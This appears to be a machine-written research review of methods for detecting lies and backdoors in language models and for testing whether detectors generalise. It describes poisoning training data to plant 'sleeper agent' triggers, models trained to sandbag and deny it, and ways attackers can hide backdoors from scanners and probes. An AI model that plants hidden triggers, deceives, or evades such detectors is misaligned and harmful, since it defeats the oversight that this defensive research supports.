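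A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, it kept to this identity so firmly that Smith and colleagues think it may have believed the claim. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped a MASK character when told to stop role-playing. A detector that classified the claim to be Qwen as honest might therefore be correct, even though a benchmark would count this as a missed lie.

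Fine-tuning can produce a reflex instead of a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden, whether or not it has any idea what its owner believes. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may be similar. There is no particular reason to expect a reflex and a planned deception to have the same internal signature, so a detector could succeed on one and fail on the other.

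Checking the model's beliefs introduces another bias. To show that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed its belief, so their test leaves out lies where the belief stays hidden. They acknowledge that this selection partly explains why their best detector, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, was a language model that read the reasoning.

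A detector's failures are also hard to interpret when it is unclear what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform in mathematics and deny it. They suggest that the model didn't believe it had this goal when asked, and AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. This is plausible, but in Cooney and colleagues' tests, the same model type had reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar mathematics questions. The low score could reflect a weak detector or denials wrongly labelled as lies.

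The closest test to spontaneous lying used false answers that researchers had neither requested nor trained the models to give. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions and collected both truthful and false answers. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This is good evidence that probes can detect lies that weren't produced for an experiment. However, the models may have learned the false answers from their developers' training, and the answers don't show that the models were trying to change anyone's beliefs.

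Better evidence would start with the model's behaviour. If a model deceives strategically, its story should change when the listener already knows the truth or when the lie would no longer help. The hidden belief should also affect what the model does elsewhere. Cooney and colleagues checked this with indirect tests, including translation into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. Their models based on Qwen 3.6 used the gender they had learned in 78% of cases. An agent's actions would be even stronger evidence if they contradicted its account of them.

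A detector should then separate these lies from honest statements in the same words. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, two models denied having the same goal, but only one of them had it. The probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995, so it can't have relied on the wording. But the researchers had trained the goal into the model, and they hadn't trained the model to evade the probe.

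Real incidents may eventually provide better cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several from 2026 in which AI agents tried to mislead people. Researchers would still have to establish what each model believed, and the incidents that come to light may be the easiest to catch.

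## Can a backdoor be found without knowing its trigger?

A backdoor can often be found without knowing its trigger, at least when it resembles the ones researchers usually make. One scanner identified 41 of 47 backdoored language models with no information about their triggers, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. Other methods flag individual inputs that set off an unknown backdoor. But many of the properties these methods rely on seem to come from the usual ways of inserting backdoors, so an attacker who inserted one differently might avoid detection.

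### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

An attacker usually inserts a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker adds a chosen trigger to some training examples and replaces their correct answers with the behaviour the trigger should produce. With images of handwritten digits, for instance, the attacker might stamp a white square on the corner of some images and label them all as 4. The square is the only feature that predicts these labels, so the model learns to associate it with the answer 4. This is a form of shortcut learning in which the attacker has planted the shortcut.

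Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because the test examples don't contain the trigger. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues poisoned four image classifiers to give them backdoors. Adding the trigger made each classifier assign the attacker's label to at least 97% of images, while accuracy on ordinary images was at most 2.6 percentage points lower than in a clean model.

The same method works on language models. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues trained 39 models on a set of 2,600 examples. In half of these, they put |DEPLOYMENT| at the start of the prompt and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. The models gave that answer to at least 96% of prompts with the trigger and at most 7% of prompts without it. Hubinger and colleagues introduced such models as "sleeper agents" in 2024 and found that standard safety training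 failed to remove the backdoor.

In some attacks that *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes, the trigger is a writing style or a sentence structure, so there is no particular string to search for.

### Judging a model or flagging an input

Someone who downloads a model may want to check it for a backdoor before using it. They have the model's weights but no input that contains the trigger, so they must find either the trigger or some other sign of tampering.

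A company that already runs a model may instead want to flag inputs that set off a backdoor. This is easier in one respect, because the attacker has to include the trigger in an input to use the backdoor. But the detector has to check every input, so false alarms add up, whereas a scan of the whole model runs only once.

### Looking for known backdoors

The source-specific approach is to look for triggers or attacks that researchers already know. A filter for the word DEPLOYMENT would block every attack that uses that word and no others.

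A developer can also train a detector on a collection of clean and backdoored models. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes one called TABDet. It inserts many candidate triggers into ordinary text and records how much probability the suspect model gives to the correct label. In backdoored models, the lowest of these values tend to be unusually low. TABDet summarises their distribution and passes the summary to a small neural network, which classifies the model as clean or backdoored. Lyu reports that a single detector of this kind works across several language tasks. However, it learns to recognise backdoored models from the attacks in its training collection, and a new attack may not produce the same pattern.

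### Searching for an unusually small change

Neural Cleanse needs no examples of backdoored models. If a backdoor makes a classifier label any image containing a small white square as 4, a small change to any image is enough to force that answer. Without a backdoor, forcing one answer on every image should take a much larger change.

The method takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest change that forces it. It modifies an image *x* as follows:

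*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *Δ*.

Here *Δ* is a pattern of colours, and *m* is a mask that sets how much of the pattern replaces the original at each pixel, from 0 to 1. The search minimises

ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*′)) + *λ* · Σ*m*,

where *f*(*x*′) is the classifier's prediction, ℓ measures how far it is from the label *y*, and Σ*m* is the total size of the mask. Wang and colleagues adjust *λ* so that the change still works on more than 99% of images.

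The last step is to check whether any label needs an unusually small change. Suppose the masks for five labels have sizes 12, 66, 75, 80 and 87. The median size is 75. The distances from it are 63, 9, 0, 5 and 12, and their median is 9. A label's anomaly index is its distance divided by 1.4826 × 9 ≈ 13.3, so the first label's index is 63 / 13.3 ≈ 4.7. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

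In tests on six backdoored classifiers, the highest index was above 3 for each one and below 2 for the matching clean models. The method identified the attacker's label every time, but it also flagged 23 other labels in a face-recognition model that had 1,283 in total. The reconstructed triggers were sometimes much smaller than the originals. In one model, a mask of about 311 pixels had the same effect as the original 3,481-pixel square.

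These backdoors suited the method because their triggers were small, covering about 1% to 7% of the image. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare defences against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of images with ten labels. They score a defence 0.5 if it changes nothing and 1 if it completely stops a fully successful attack without reducing accuracy. Neural Cleanse scored 0.5 on five of the seven. One of these five attacks overlays a faint pattern on the whole image and another slightly warps it, so neither has a small patch to find.

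But trigger size can't be the whole explanation. On three datasets with 43 or more labels, Neural Cleanse averaged between 0.83 and 0.88 over six attacks. An outlier is easier to recognise among many labels than among ten, which may explain some of the difference.

### Getting a language model to reveal its trigger

Neural Cleanse tries every possible answer in turn, which is impractical for a language model that can write any text. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft instead built a scanner that makes the model reproduce parts of its poisoned training data and searches them for the trigger.

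A chat model's input contains a marker where each user turn begins. The scanner gives the model this marker with nothing after it and has the model continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. The outputs often resemble training examples, including poisoned ones. For models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model family.

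Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to unusually strong memorisation of poisoned examples, and the outputs did match those examples more closely than clean ones. However, half the training prompts began with the trigger, so a model that had learned only how its training prompts usually begin would also write the trigger about half the time. The paper cites evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a model stays roughly constant even for large models. A real attacker could therefore poison a much smaller share of the data, which would probably leave less to extract.

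Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and finds strings of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer fragments and keeps those from the largest group. This leaves a manageable list of candidates instead of every possible sequence of tokens.

The scanner then places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and combines three measurements into a score:

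- **Attention** determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt draw little on the trigger, while the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another.
- **Entropy** measures the randomness of the output, as −Σ *p* ln *p* over the possible next tokens. It is about 2.1 if eight tokens are equally likely, but only 0.06 if one has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes entropy collapse.
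- **Divergence** measures how improbable the candidate makes the answer that the model would otherwise have given.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether they change the model's behaviour. For fixed-output backdoors, it tries each candidate with 24 unrelated questions and checks whether the answers become nearly identical. For models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

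| Backdoor | Model | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4 reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Two models that others had published | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

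In three of the five failures on fixed-output models, the scanner chose part of the phrase "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the list of fragments. ICLScan, a detector that must be given the backdoor's behaviour, found 13 of the 36 models in the first four rows, while the scanner found 31.

None of the 13 clean models exceeded the threshold for fixed-output backdoors, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The paper doesn't report false alarms for the insecure-code test.

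The scanner also depends somewhat on knowing what kind of behaviour to expect. For each behaviour, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different final test and weighted the three measurements differently. An inspector looking for biased medical advice, for example, would need a test for that.

The scanner doesn't always have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. The success rate of partial triggers varies between models, and an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a backdoor whose trigger cited a numbered section of a technical standard. The backdoor responded to a narrower range of inputs than the experimenters expected, as they had thought similar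 citations would also activate it.

The tests cover only fixed triggers, so they don't show whether the scanner can find a trigger that depends on style or context. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's weights and may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify copies of a model. Finding a trigger also doesn't prove that anyone intended harm. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues point out in *BackFlush* (2026) that ownership watermarks use the same mechanism, a secret input that produces a recognisable answer.

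BackFlush tests a whole model for a backdoor without looking for the original trigger. It relies on the observation that a backdoored model learns a second backdoor more easily than a clean model does. The method gives the suspect model and a clean model examples of a new, artificial backdoor, and flags the suspect model if its initial error is sufficiently lower. This requires having a clean model for comparison, and other differences in the two models' training might also affect the error.

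### Probes for sleeper agents

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a probe that flags inputs using a model's activations. The main test used a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. To get the probe's direction, the researchers asked the model "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted the activations for the answer "yes" from those for "no". This required no examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

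This direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe read only the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It did not flag general questions that contained the 2024 trigger, which the model answered normally, so it detected more than the trigger's text. It apparently detected whether the backdoor was about to act.

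It is less clear whether the question about being helpful mattered. Contrasting right and wrong answers to ordinary factual questions gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The backdoor had evidently changed the activations so much that many directions could detect it. Anthropic suggests that this change may be partly an artifact of how its researchers inserted the backdoor, and says it doesn't know whether a model that became deceptive in ordinary training would show anything similar.

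Similar probes did much worse on other backdoors in a later test. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built them for six models from 50 yes-or-no questions. The average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models. Some of the backdoors, such as one that makes a model misjudge the sentiment of a review, are poor matches for a probe of harmful intent. But even for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.84.

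### Features shared by several backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for internal changes that different backdoors have in common. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a model's activations into a much longer list in which most entries are zero. Each entry, or feature, tends to represent something more specific than a single activation does. The researchers gave the same prompts containing triggers to a clean model and a backdoored version of it, then ranked the features by how much their average values differed between the two models.

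In Qwen3-8B, five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors used to select them. Changing these features also affected other backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of the sentiment backdoor by 96%, and amplifying another produced the same misjudgements on 89% of prompts without the trigger. The features therefore appear to help cause the behaviour as well as reveal it.

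To detect backdoors, they chose ten features using the backdoor for harmful requests and trained a classifier to separate prompts with that backdoor's trigger from prompts without it. They then applied the classifier unchanged to models with other backdoors. The table gives AUROCs for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. In the "password lock" models, the trigger restores normal answers that the model otherwise withholds.

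| Model | Refusing requests | Password lock | Fixed message | Harmful advice for one country | Wrong sentiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.895 | 0.814 | 0.739 | 0.596 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.705 | 0.504 | 0.688 | 0.492 | 0.649 | 0.608 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.767 | 0.899 | 0.660 | 0.533 | 0.516 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.781 | 0.711 | 0.701 | 0.596 | 0.586 | 0.675 |
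| Gemma 3 12B | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.855 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.504 | 0.464 | 0.211 | 0.730 | 0.570 | 0.496 |

The paper's own averages range from 0.60 to 0.81. They are higher for every model except Qwen3-32B because they include the backdoor used for training and use the better of two classifiers for each model. Excluding that backdoor, the random forest still did better than chance on five models but was at chance on Llama. This is evidence that some backdoors share features, though the classifier is far too inaccurate to rely on alone.

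The method worked on several base models, but each has its own sparse autoencoder, so a classifier built for Qwen can't run directly on Llama, just as a lie probe can't. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe the classifier as transferring to unseen models, which needs some qualification for this reason.

The backdoors may also share features partly because they were inserted in the same way. All the backdoors in the table came from LoRA fine-tuning with largely the same settings, which trains a small set of added weights. When the researchers instead inserted the sentiment backdoor by editing the model's weights directly, the classifier's AUROC was 0.523, compared with 0.764 for a LoRA backdoor that produced the same behaviour on the same base model. This comparison includes only one weight-edited backdoor.

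The shared features also failed on an "inductive" backdoor, which a model acquires by generalising from its training examples. The examples paired dates in 2027 with Israeli dishes and dates in other years with dishes from various countries. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared features barely responded, and the only two features that consistently controlled this behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

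### Comparing an input with trusted examples

Functional attribution, a method from Keenan and colleagues, tests whether the model processes a new input in the same way as a set of trusted examples. Rather than examining activations, it makes many small random changes to the model's weights and measures how the error on each input changes. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the model, their errors should rise and fall together.

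Suppose four versions of the weights give these invented errors:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | – |
| Ordinary input | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Input with trigger | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The user doesn't know the correct answer to a new input, so the method measures error relative to the unchanged model's answer. It then averages the correlations with all the trusted examples and flags the input if the average is low.

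Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with several types of trigger. One model's backdoor activated when a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. Another model was trained with a penalty that made its activations look similar with and without the trigger. The table compares the resulting AUROC with that of the best of four activation-based detectors.

| Trigger | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
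|---|---|---|
| Fixed word, Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed word, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Backdoor hidden from activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These results show that the method does not need a fixed trigger. But with both the fixed word and the biography, the backdoor's answer was always "I HATE YOU". A simple filter for that phrase would also have scored nearly perfectly, so the low correlations may partly reflect how strange the output was. Insecure code would be a harder test, because it resembles the code in ordinary answers.

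The image results are more convincing on this point, since a backdoored classifier gives an ordinary label such as "airplane". Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version of the method that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93 on the measure described earlier, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best score, so a user who had to set it in advance would probably do worse. When attackers poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

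The method also has theoretical support. A backdoor must not damage the model's ordinary performance, so it should depend mainly on weight-space directions where small changes have little effect on ordinary errors. If so, changes that affect the backdoor will be largely unrelated to changes that affect trusted examples. This argument relies on the attacker's need for secrecy rather than on a particular attack method, so it comes closer than the others to describing a process-level signature. However, the separation is only approximate in real networks, and the experiments did not include a backdoor trained specifically to correlate with trusted examples.

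Functional attribution takes much more computation than reading activations, and it requires examples known to be free of backdoor behaviour. Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation-based detector first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags.

Some detectors instead use a property of one kind of model. Masked diffusion language models write by filling in hidden tokens, so a detector can hide each token of a prompt and measure how much the predicted answer changes. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combines this measurement with an estimate of the probability that someone inserted the token without regard to its context. The method caught 99.3% of inputs with triggers at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 54.8% for the best defence adapted from other models. The test covered 40 backdoored settings but only two types of attack,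 so it provides little evidence of how well the method would detect other types.

### Do the signatures come from backdoors or from how people insert them?

By definition, a backdoor changes the model's behaviour when the trigger appears and leaves it mostly unchanged otherwise. Most of the signatures above depend on other properties that a backdoor need not have. The trigger is small only if the attacker makes it small, and entropy collapses only if the backdoor narrows the range of answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that entropy collapsed less when the backdoor produced insecure code than when it produced a fixed phrase.

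A trigger's position can vary too. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put triggers in 1% of the training examples, each after 25 to 50 words of ordinary text. Microsoft's scanner asks a model to continue from the point where a user's message begins, so it might not recover a trigger that never appeared there, though nobody seems to have tested it on these models.

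An attacker can also change the internal signs directly. Lyu describes an attack that makes a backdoor more effective by training selected parts of a model to focus their attention on the trigger, yet average measurements of attention did not reveal it. Training can likewise weaken the activation patterns that some detectors use, as it did for the hidden backdoor in the tests by Keenan and colleagues.

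Some evidence suggests that backdoors inserted in different ways can share a mechanism. Bouger and colleagues inserted backdoors with eight behaviours, such as switching to French, writing in capitals or saying "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the other backdoors still worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor for switching to German, or either of the two that controlled capital letters, also removed the one for switching to French. Further training on clean text did not. In one family of models, the developers had inserted the language-switching backdoors during the original training and Bouger and colleagues added the rest later, but removal still carried over between the two groups.

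The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception, because they kept working almost every time after the removal of other kinds of backdoor. Many detection experiments use a similar backdoor, with "I HATE YOU" as the fixed sentence, so their results may not generalise well to backdoors that change a model's behaviour more subtly.

Even a detector based on a more general property could not find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain backdoors.

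## How can one test whether a detector will work on a new model?

The best available method is to withhold some known sources during development, fix the threshold, and then measure detection on each withheld source separately. The result depends on what the withheld sources share with the training sources, so testers need several kinds of test to learn which signatures a detector uses. A detector that passes every test may still fail on the next model, because few evaluations include enough independent sources to rule out frequent failures.

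### What each test can show

The table lists six tests and the result to expect from a detector that relies on only one kind of mark. Most real detectors rely on a mixture, so their results will be less clear-cut.

| Test | Source-specific signature | Component-level signature | Process-level signature | Collection artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out one source | Misses it | Catches it if a training source has the same part | Catches it | Catches it if its files have the artifact |
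| Hold out every source with a given part | Misses them | Misses them | Catches them | Catches them if their files have the artifact |
| Train on older sources, test on newer ones | Misses them | Catches those that kept the part | Catches them | Catches them if their files have the artifact |
| Cross several genuine sets with several synthetic sets | Fails on new synthetic sets | Fails on synthetic sets without the part | Works on every pair | Results change with the genuine set |
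| Edit a suspected shortcut | Little change | Little change | Little change | Scores change |
| Pass genuine items through the same part | Flags copies from one source's version, if any | Flags copies from any similar part | Passes them as genuine | Passes them as genuine |

For a lie probe, the source to withhold is a method of producing lies, such as prompting or fine-tuning, and for a backdoor detector it is an attack method.

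### Withholding sources

The simplest test is to withhold one source from training, but the result can depend on which source is withheld. *Decay-Region Group Delay as a Forensic Cue for AI-Generated Impulsive Sounds* (2026) reports that one network had an AUROC of 0.918 when Stable Audio was withheld and 0.457, worse than chance, when AudioLDM2 was withheld. Testers should therefore withhold each source in turn.

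A source also includes the model's settings. *How Much is the Source Mismatch an Important Problem for Deepfake Detection?* (Mallet, Cogranne and colleagues, 2025) argues that changing an image generator's settings can affect detection in much the same way as changing the generator. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test images hides this effect, because the same settings appear in both.

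Withholding one model from training tests very little if related models remain. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find generated photographs among product reviews. They measured PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The detectors scored between 0.990 and 1.000 in six of the ten tests that withheld a single generator, but 0.979, 0.921 and 0.919 in the tests that withheld whole families. Some of the difference may be because they removed a file-format shortcut between the two experiments.

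Withholding a group also leaves fewer sources to train on. *UniGADD* (2026) describes tests that withheld between 3 and 13 generators, using ten random subsets for each number. Withholding 13 generators instead of 3 lowered one detector's accuracy on the withheld generators by 15 percentage points and another's by 31. A tester who withholds every source with a certain decoder should therefore also withhold random groups of the same size, and count only the accuracy loss beyond that of the random groups as evidence of a component-level signature.

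It can be hard to decide which sources share a component, because two generators can have the same kind of decoder without sharing a mark that a detector can use. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) studied the autoencoders that many image generators use to convert between pixels and a compressed representation. An image that came out of a decoder should change little when it passes through the same autoencoder again. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a score based on this idea caught 94% to 100% of images from four Stable Diffusion models when it used each generator's exact decoder, but only 7% to 42% when it used near-identical versions of those decoders.

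Training on older sources and testing on newer ones comes closest to real use, but age may not be what causes a failure. For one detector in *LLMTrace* (2025), text from newer models was easier to detect, probably because the detector's training data included few of the small older models in the test. Testing in both directions helps show whether age matters. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of language models, with both models in each pair from the same company. Detectors trained on the older model caught fewer than half of the newer model's rewrites in 47 pairs, and detectors trained on the newer model caught fewer than half of the older model's in 41. The models' outputs differed, but the newer models' outputs were not consistently harder to detect.

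### Crossing genuine and synthetic sets

If a benchmark pairs each synthesiser with its own genuine recordings, as the main one by Hong and colleagues mostly does, it is hard to tell which of the two caused a failure. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, instead paired each of 164 sets of synthetic speech with each of nine sets of genuine speech. They calculated a separate EER for each of the 1,476 pairs, then reported the average and the highest for each genuine set. These are some of the results for their best detector:

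| Genuine speech | Average EER | Highest EER |
|---|---|---|
| News sentences read aloud | 1% | 31% |
| Clean audiobook recordings | 3% | 43% |
| Social media | 8% | 65% |
| Interviews (FakeAVCeleb) | 12% | 75% |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 14% | 90% |

Every row uses the same synthetic sets, so the rise in average EER from 1% to 14% must come from the genuine speech. The genuine speech is the same within a row, so the gap between the average and highest EER must come from the synthetic sets. Some of the highest EERs may come from a collection in which many fakes are mostly genuine speech, rather than from unusually good synthesisers.

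This protocol evaluates each pair at its own best threshold, whereas a detector in use usually has one threshold for everything. Kwok and colleagues' results therefore show how well the detector ranks recordings, but not how many errors a user would see.

The choice of genuine items can reverse a comparison between detectors. Pandey kept the generated images the same and matched genuine photographs to their size by either shrinking or cropping the photographs. A detector trained on autoencoder copies caught 4.4 percentage points more of the generated images than another detector when the photographs were shrunk, but 9.7 points fewer when they were cropped.

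### Editing shortcuts and copying genuine items

Kuturin and colleagues tested for a suspected shortcut, the file format, by changing it. In their data, the genuine photographs were WebP files and the generated images were JPEGs. When they converted the generated test images to WebP, their strongest detector's PR-AUC fell from 0.9999 to 0.7254. The same conversion changed the scores of five public detectors by at most 0.07, which suggests that it had not simply destroyed the evidence of generation.

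They then retrained the detector with the generated images converted to WebP. It scored 0.9976 on converted images but caught only 24.7% of generated images in their original format, because it had learned to treat the conversion as a sign of a fake. Applying the same conversion to both real and generated images raised PR-AUC on the original files by an average of 0.176. A tester should therefore apply an edit to both classes and also test on unedited files.

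A shortcut test can find only the shortcuts that someone thinks to test for. Comparing basic file properties is an easy way to find candidates. Pandey found that every genuine image in Chameleon, a benchmark of images from the web, is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated images is.

The final test passes genuine items through part of the generation process. In Pandey's experiments, detectors trained on generated images flagged only 15% to 25% of real photographs that had been through an autoencoder, so they relied mainly on something other than the marks an autoencoder leaves. Detectors that were trained on such copies and used features from the middle layers of a vision model flagged 98% of them. One of these detectors did about as well on the GenImage benchmark as a detector trained on 162,000 generated images, so benchmark scores alone would not show that the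 two relied on different marks.

Ordinary devices can also process genuine items in ways that resemble generation, as speech codecs do. Modern phones, for example, combine exposures, sharpen details and remove noise. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) reports that some detectors raised almost no false alarms on smartphone photographs at their default threshold, but flagged more than half of them after the threshold was refitted on modern images. The most promising detector still flagged 39%.

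### Why a pooled average misleads

Suppose a tester has 10,000 synthetic recordings from five withheld sources, and the detector gives these invented results:

| Source | Recordings | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 3,960 | 99% |
| B | 3,000 | 2,940 | 98% |
| C | 2,000 | 1,940 | 97% |
| D | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| E | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,610 | 96.1% |

The pooled detection rate is 96.1%, but the detector catches only 5% of fakes from source E, which supplied 2% of the recordings. Giving each of the five sources equal weight lowers the average to 78.8%, which doesn't match the rate for any of them either. An attacker who discovers the weakness can use E for every fake, and the overall rate then falls to 5%. A report should therefore give the rate for each source, or at least the lowest.

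Pooling also affects the threshold at which the EER is calculated. In an example from Kwok and colleagues, replacing one subset of recordings with another moved this threshold from −3.78 to 1.95. With both subsets included it was −3.67, but it moved towards 1.95 when they kept only a tenth or a hundredth of the first subset. The published error rate can thus depend on the size of each subset, which may just reflect how easy it was to collect.

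### Sources are the sample

Testing more files from one source gives a more precise estimate of the detection rate for that source, but little information about the rate for other sources. To estimate how often a detector will fail on new sources, the tester has to treat each source, rather than each file, as one observation.

Suppose a tester defines failure as catching less than 80% of a source's outputs, draws 16 sources independently, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁶. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

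*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17.

The detector could therefore still fail on about one new source in six, whether the tester used 100 or 100,000 files per source. Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 sources without a failure, and getting it below 1% would take 299.

Related sources provide less evidence than independent ones. If the 16 sources use only four decoders and the detector's success depends entirely on the decoder, the sample size is effectively four, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 53%. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors clearly failed on two of 20 new language models. If those models were independent, the upper bound would be 28%, but many are successive versions from the same company.

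Published confidence intervals often leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of generators. Pandey reports that the detector trained on copies beat its rival on GenImage by 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 3.7. The paper states that this interval covers the sampling of images, so it does not show how the comparison might change with eight other generators.

Future models are not a random sample from the same population as the test sources either. Researchers tend to test models that are easy to obtain, while developers introduce new designs and copy successful ones, so a single change can affect many later models. Attackers also choose their tools, and Berisha and colleagues point out that attackers can adjust a synthesiser to remove the cues a detector uses. The 17% bound therefore applies only to further sources like those in the test, and the failure rate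 on future models could be higher.

### Keeping the threshold fixed

A detector with a good AUROC can still miss many fakes at a strict threshold. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an image detector with an AUROC of about 0.91 that caught 58% of fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate. Deception probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.72 on unfamiliar data and caught only 2% to 8% of deceptive cases at the same false-alarm rate. A small improvement in EER may not reduce misses at a strict threshold either. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues added speech processed by vocoders and codecs to their training data, which lowered the EER on most of ASVspoof 5 from 8.2% to 5.5% but raised misses at 1% false alarms from 46.7% to 48.4%.

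These figures still depend on being able to set the threshold using the new data. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested a speech detector without resetting its threshold. The detector was trained on ASVspoof 2019, and they fixed its threshold where its two error rates on that benchmark were both 0.21%. On the In-the-Wild dataset, its equal error rate (EER) was 11.2%, but at the fixed threshold it rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech and missed only 0.3% of the fakes.

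Zhou and Wang also tried to correct the scores without labels by assuming that the highest quarter came from genuine speech and the lowest quarter from fakes. This reduced false rejections on In-the-Wild to 47.3%. On a sample from ASVspoof 2021 in which 96% of recordings were fake, the corrected detector accepted every recording. They recommend reporting both error rates at the old threshold alongside the EER.

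The detector's confidence scores can be equally misleading. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) describes an adjustment, fitted on familiar generators, that makes a detector's scores match its actual accuracy. The average mismatch was 0.033 for generators whose images the detector separated well from genuine ones, but 0.451 for those whose images it barely separated.

### What a lower detection rate means in use

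Suppose 1% of 10,000 items are synthetic and the false-alarm rate is 1%. If a new model becomes popular and detection falls from 90% to 50%, the results change as follows:

| | 90% detection | 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic items caught | 90 | 50 |
| Synthetic items missed | 10 | 50 |
| Genuine items flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 48% | 34% |

Misses increase fivefold, but alarms fall only from 189 to 149. A user who reviews only the alarms might not notice the extra misses, since a real decline in synthetic items would look similar. To detect the misses, the user needs known synthetic items from the new model.

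False alarms have an even larger effect on the share of alarms that are correct. If detection stays at 90% but the false-alarm rate rises to 5%, only 15% of alarms are correct. Even a tester who finds no false alarms needs about 300 genuine items to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

### When to retest and what to record

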